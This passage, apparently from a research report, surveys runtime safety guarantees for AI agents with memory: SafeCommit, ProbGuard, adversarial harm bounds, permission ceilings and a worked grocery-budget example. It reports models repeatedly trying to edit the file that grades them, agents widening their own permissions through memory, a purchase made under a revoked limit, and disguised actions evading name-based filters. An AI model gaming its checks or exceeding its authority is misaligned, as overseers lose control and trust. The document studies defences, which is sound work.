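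A certifier can learn little about agents from these results. Karnik and Bansal assume that the model always writes its most likely next token, so each state has only one future and there is no opponent. The state also leaves out most of the stored context on which later tokens depend. The failure set contains only offensive wording, so it omits other ways an agent can fail, such as overspending.

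### Acting only when every plausible world is safe

ReGuard's formula turns the agent's internal state into a single estimate of the world. Pandya and colleagues note that the agent's knowledge may fit several states of the world, and that a robust version would require all of them to be safe. ReGuard may learn some caution from ambiguous text during training, but its formula does not require more caution when the agent is less certain, so it does not yet provide a belief-conditioned guarantee.

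Akewar and Ranjan (2026), in *SafeCommit*, fill this gap for agents with memory. In their example, an agent must delete temporary files and then send a completion note. Its memory lists a folder as disposable and an address as approved. Both entries may be right, but someone may since have put shared results in the folder, or an attacker may have planted the address. Deleting the folder would be unsafe in the first case and sending the note in the second, so SafeCommit allows neither action yet.

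The agent first looks for a check with few side effects that would rule out the possibilities blocking its action, such as looking up who owns the folder. Asking the user "are you sure?" may not rule any of them out. If no check is worth doing, the agent waits, asks a person to decide or gives up.

SafeCommit scores each possible world by how well it fits the evidence, including the age of the records and tool results. It uses conformal prediction on past cases to set a cut-off that keeps the true world in the list with probability at least 1 − α. An action that is safe in every listed world is then unsafe in reality with probability at most α. If there is a chance β that nobody proposed the true world, the limit rises to α + β. A missing theory causes the same problem for the harm bound described earlier.

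The guarantee has to hold when the agent acts. If the agent rebuilds the list after each of two probes, it builds three lists in total, and any of them could omit the true world. Unless the calibration covers the whole sequence, the upper limit on the probability of such an omission is 3α.

Akewar and Ranjan tested the method in a simulator with α set to 5%. An agent that trusted the most plausible world took an unsafe action in 41.2% of cases, compared with 2.6% for SafeCommit. Without probes, SafeCommit was just as safe but gave up in 52.8% of cases. With an average of 0.55 probes per case, it never gave up. However, the test involved no language model, and the true world was always among the candidates that SafeCommit scored, so the results don't show how large β would be for a real agent.

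### Guarantees from an agent's logs

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) predicts danger from records of an agent's past behaviour. Suppose a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Engineers choose a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. They then count how often each combination of facts follows another in the records. The counts give a Markov chain, a table of the probability of moving from each combination to the next. In the paper's example, 184 steps began with the robot in the kitchen and the stove off, and the stove came on in 31 of them, so the table gives this change a probability of 17%. While the robot works, ProbGuard uses the table to calculate the probability that the robot will stay safe, and intervenes if this falls too low.

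In simulated driving, ProbGuard gave warnings up to 15.8 seconds before a violation, at a threshold that caused no false alarms. In tests with household agents, asking the agent to reconsider reduced unsafe behaviour by 65%, and the agent still completed 80% as many tasks as it did without monitoring. A stricter version that halted the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but the agent completed fewer tasks.

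ProbGuard's table describes how the agent behaved when it produced the logs. If the agent's memory changes that behavior, the table's probabilities no longer apply. In the coding example at the start of this report, strategies stored from ordinary tasks were enough to cut the refusal rate almost in half.

Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, avoid this by treating the agent itself as the opponent. Their table describes only how tools respond to each kind of call, and the calculation assumes that the agent always makes the most harmful call the filter permits. If *H*ₖ(*s*) is the highest probability of harm within *k* calls from situation *s*, then

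*H*ₖ(*s*) = maxₐ Σₛ′ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *H*ₖ₋₁(*s*′).

*H* is 1 once harm has occurred and 0 once the agent has stopped and handed control to a person. In the highway game, the car tried to prevent harm while the person tried to cause it. Here the calculation assumes that the agent acts to make harm as likely as possible and that the tools respond by chance. The bound therefore holds whatever the agent has come to believe, and an operator can replace the model without recalculating the bound. With the same filter, seven controllers, six of them language models, had no unsafe outcomes in 1,050 episodes, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%.

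The method requires that stopping is possible and safe at any time and that tools respond the same way to every agent. The chosen facts must include everything that affects what a call will do. Baheri and Wei allow for small violations of this last condition. If the rest of the conversation can shift the outcome probabilities of a call by a total of η, the bound on harm over *T* calls rises by at most *T*η/2. For 20 calls and an η of 0.01, the increase is at most 10 percentage points.

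Ruling out rare hazards takes a lot of data. Baheri and Wei allow for limited data by using the worst probabilities compatible with the logs. Suppose a payment tool charged the expected amount in all 10,000 logged cases, and the certificate covers 20 combinations of situation and call with 99% confidence. If each call has two possible results, their formula gives a worst-case chance of a wrong charge of 2%. The binomial bound used to test the car gives only 0.08% from the same logs, so a certifier should ask for that bound where a single rare event accounts for most of the risk.

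### Permissions that learning cannot widen

An operator can also guarantee limits on what the agent can do without guaranteeing anything about its beliefs. This is the software equivalent of a fixed worst case. *Governed Individuation* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a ceiling on the agent's authority. For example, the agent might be allowed to read files and edit ordinary code but never to touch tests, passwords or its own permissions. A gate works out the effect of each proposed action and blocks anything above the ceiling. The agent's memory, skills and weights can change freely, but the agent can't modify the ceiling or the gate. Raising the ceiling requires the operator's cryptographic signature, but lowering it doesn't.

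The theorem shows that the probability of the agent ever exceeding its authority is at most the sum of three probabilities: that the gate misjudges an effect, that something bypasses the gate, and that someone forges the records that identify the ceiling. This bound doesn't depend on what the agent learns. Badly mistaken beliefs may make the agent useless, but they can't give it more authority.

The gate has to check combinations of actions as well as single ones. An agent may have permission to read a password and permission to send messages, but neither permission covers sending someone the password. A filter that checks only the name of each action would miss this.

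Qin and colleagues tested the gate on small models that were repeatedly told their code was still failing. On its hardest task, each model tried in all 12 runs to edit the file that graded it, and the gate blocked every attempt. When the researchers disguised forbidden actions, filters based on names missed most of them, and only a gate that tracked what each action touched caught them all. No checker can be correct for every possible program, so this approach suits agents with a fixed list of tools better than agents that can run any code.

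An agent could gain authority through its memory without anyone noticing. *Governable Individuals* (Qin, Luan et al., 2026) describes a robot that learns to grip lower because a glass shelf bends, which is harmless. If the robot stores this lesson as a general rule to override grip limits when uncertain, it has given itself a new permission. A shopping agent could make the same mistake by remembering one approved overspend as "the user doesn't mind going over budget".

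*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) sets a fixed ceiling on an agent's permissions and makes the permissions within it depend on evidence. A trading agent tested in calm markets might lose the right to trade alone when prices become volatile, even though the agent hasn't changed. It can regain that right when the evidence applies again, but its permissions can never exceed the ceiling. This resembles a belief-conditioned guarantee, except that the conditions depend on evidence held outside the agent. Shajari tested the method only in a simulated trading system.

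### A certificate for a shopping agent

Suppose a household lets an agent buy groceries from one online shop and spend up to $50 a week. The agent remembers past orders and preferences. Its certificate can follow the same steps as the car's, with these changes:

| Step | In the shopping certificate | What happens to the car's method |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Charges never exceed $50 in any week | Carries over |
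| Belief | A list of amounts the agent may already have committed | Needs a substitute for exact probabilities; the calculation of all future beliefs has none |
| Bound | A spending limit inside the payment tool | Needs a substitute for limits on people's movements; a limit on how text can change beliefs has none |
| Test | Simulated weeks with realistic memories | The binomial bound carries over; the sampling needs a substitute |
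| Monitor | A check immediately before each payment | Carries over |
| Fallback | Leave the order unpaid and ask the user | Carries over where waiting is safe |

The claim should use the amount charged to the card, including delivery and tax, because the agent may misread the total on a page. The margin is $50 minus the week's charges. Checking each cart separately isn't enough, since three $20 orders would each pass but cost $60 in total. The certificate must also require every purchase to go through a payment tool the agent can't alter.

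The agent's beliefs matter when the card record is incomplete. Suppose the agent tried to order $14 of coffee on Monday, and its memory records only that the payment page showed an error. The shop charges the card when it ships the order, so the card record doesn't yet show whether the order went through. On Tuesday the cart holds $38 of groceries. Buying them will bring the week's total to $38 if the coffee order failed and $52 if it succeeded.

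If the agent is 90% sure that the coffee order failed, a filter that uses a single estimate calculates a margin of $12 and lets the agent order the groceries. A belief-conditioned filter with a 20% threshold does the same. SafeCommit's rule blocks the order as long as both possibilities remain on its list, and sends the agent to the shop's order history, which settles the question with almost no effort. The car at the 10-metre mark had to decide with the readings it already had, but the shopping agent can usually wait, so it has little reason to dismiss an unlikely possibility that it could check.

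Engineers can't calculate in advance everything the agent might come to believe, so the certificate has to require a fresh check before every order.

The car's bound came partly from physics, because a pedestrian can cross at no more than 2 metres per second, whatever the car believes. Nothing similar limits what a web page can contain or how far a deceptive message could change an agent's beliefs. An inference hypothesis for this agent would have to assume that nobody can mislead it about anything important, and no certifier should accept that assumption. The payment tool instead limits the effect of being misled. It keeps its own record of spending and rejects any charge that would take the week's total above $50, even if a message has convinced the agent that the budget is $500.

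The payment tool enforces this limit by adding up charges and comparing the total with $50, so engineers can verify the tool with ordinary software methods, as they can the simple controller in the Simplex design. They still need to test the rest of the agent for wrong purchases, duplicate orders and unnecessary stops. If 4,603 simulated weeks produce no duplicate orders, the engineers can be 99% confident that the rate is below 0.1% a week, but a rate of 0.1% a week would still mean a 5% chance of at least one duplicate in a year.

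The simulated weeks have to include deceptive sellers, old memories, summaries of summaries and notes written by an earlier model. When the operator installs a new model, the spending limit remains valid, but the engineers have to repeat these tests.

The monitor has to use the current budget. Shajari reports a failure described by the security organisation OWASP, in which a user lowers a purchasing agent's spending limit but the agent completes its purchase under the old authorisation. To prevent this, Shajari numbers each version of the agent's authority. If the household lowers the budget to $30 while an order approved under version 41 is waiting, the current version becomes 42, and the payment tool refuses the order until the agent obtains new approval.

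For most orders, the fallback can simply be not to pay. This fails for a standing weekly order, if the shop ships it unless the customer changes it in time and bills the household's account later. The payment tool can't stop that charge, so doing nothing causes the overspend. A certificate that covers standing orders needs a recovery policy that acts early enough. If the agent can remove only a few items, the formula for *V* gives the exact point at which it has to start, and the fallback removes the most expensive items first. If prices can change before shipping, the calculation has to use the highest prices the shop might charge.

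A spending limit does not prevent harm unrelated to money. Suppose someone in the household tells the agent about a peanut allergy, and the agent later leaves it out when summarizing its memory. A $6 packet of peanut biscuits would still be within the limit. The household could keep a list of forbidden ingredients outside the agent's memory, and the payment tool could compare it with the shop's product data. But the list can't cover needs that nobody has written down. For those, a certifier can only measure how often the agent makes a harmful purchase in sampled households. The result applies only to that version of the agent, with memories like the ones in the test.
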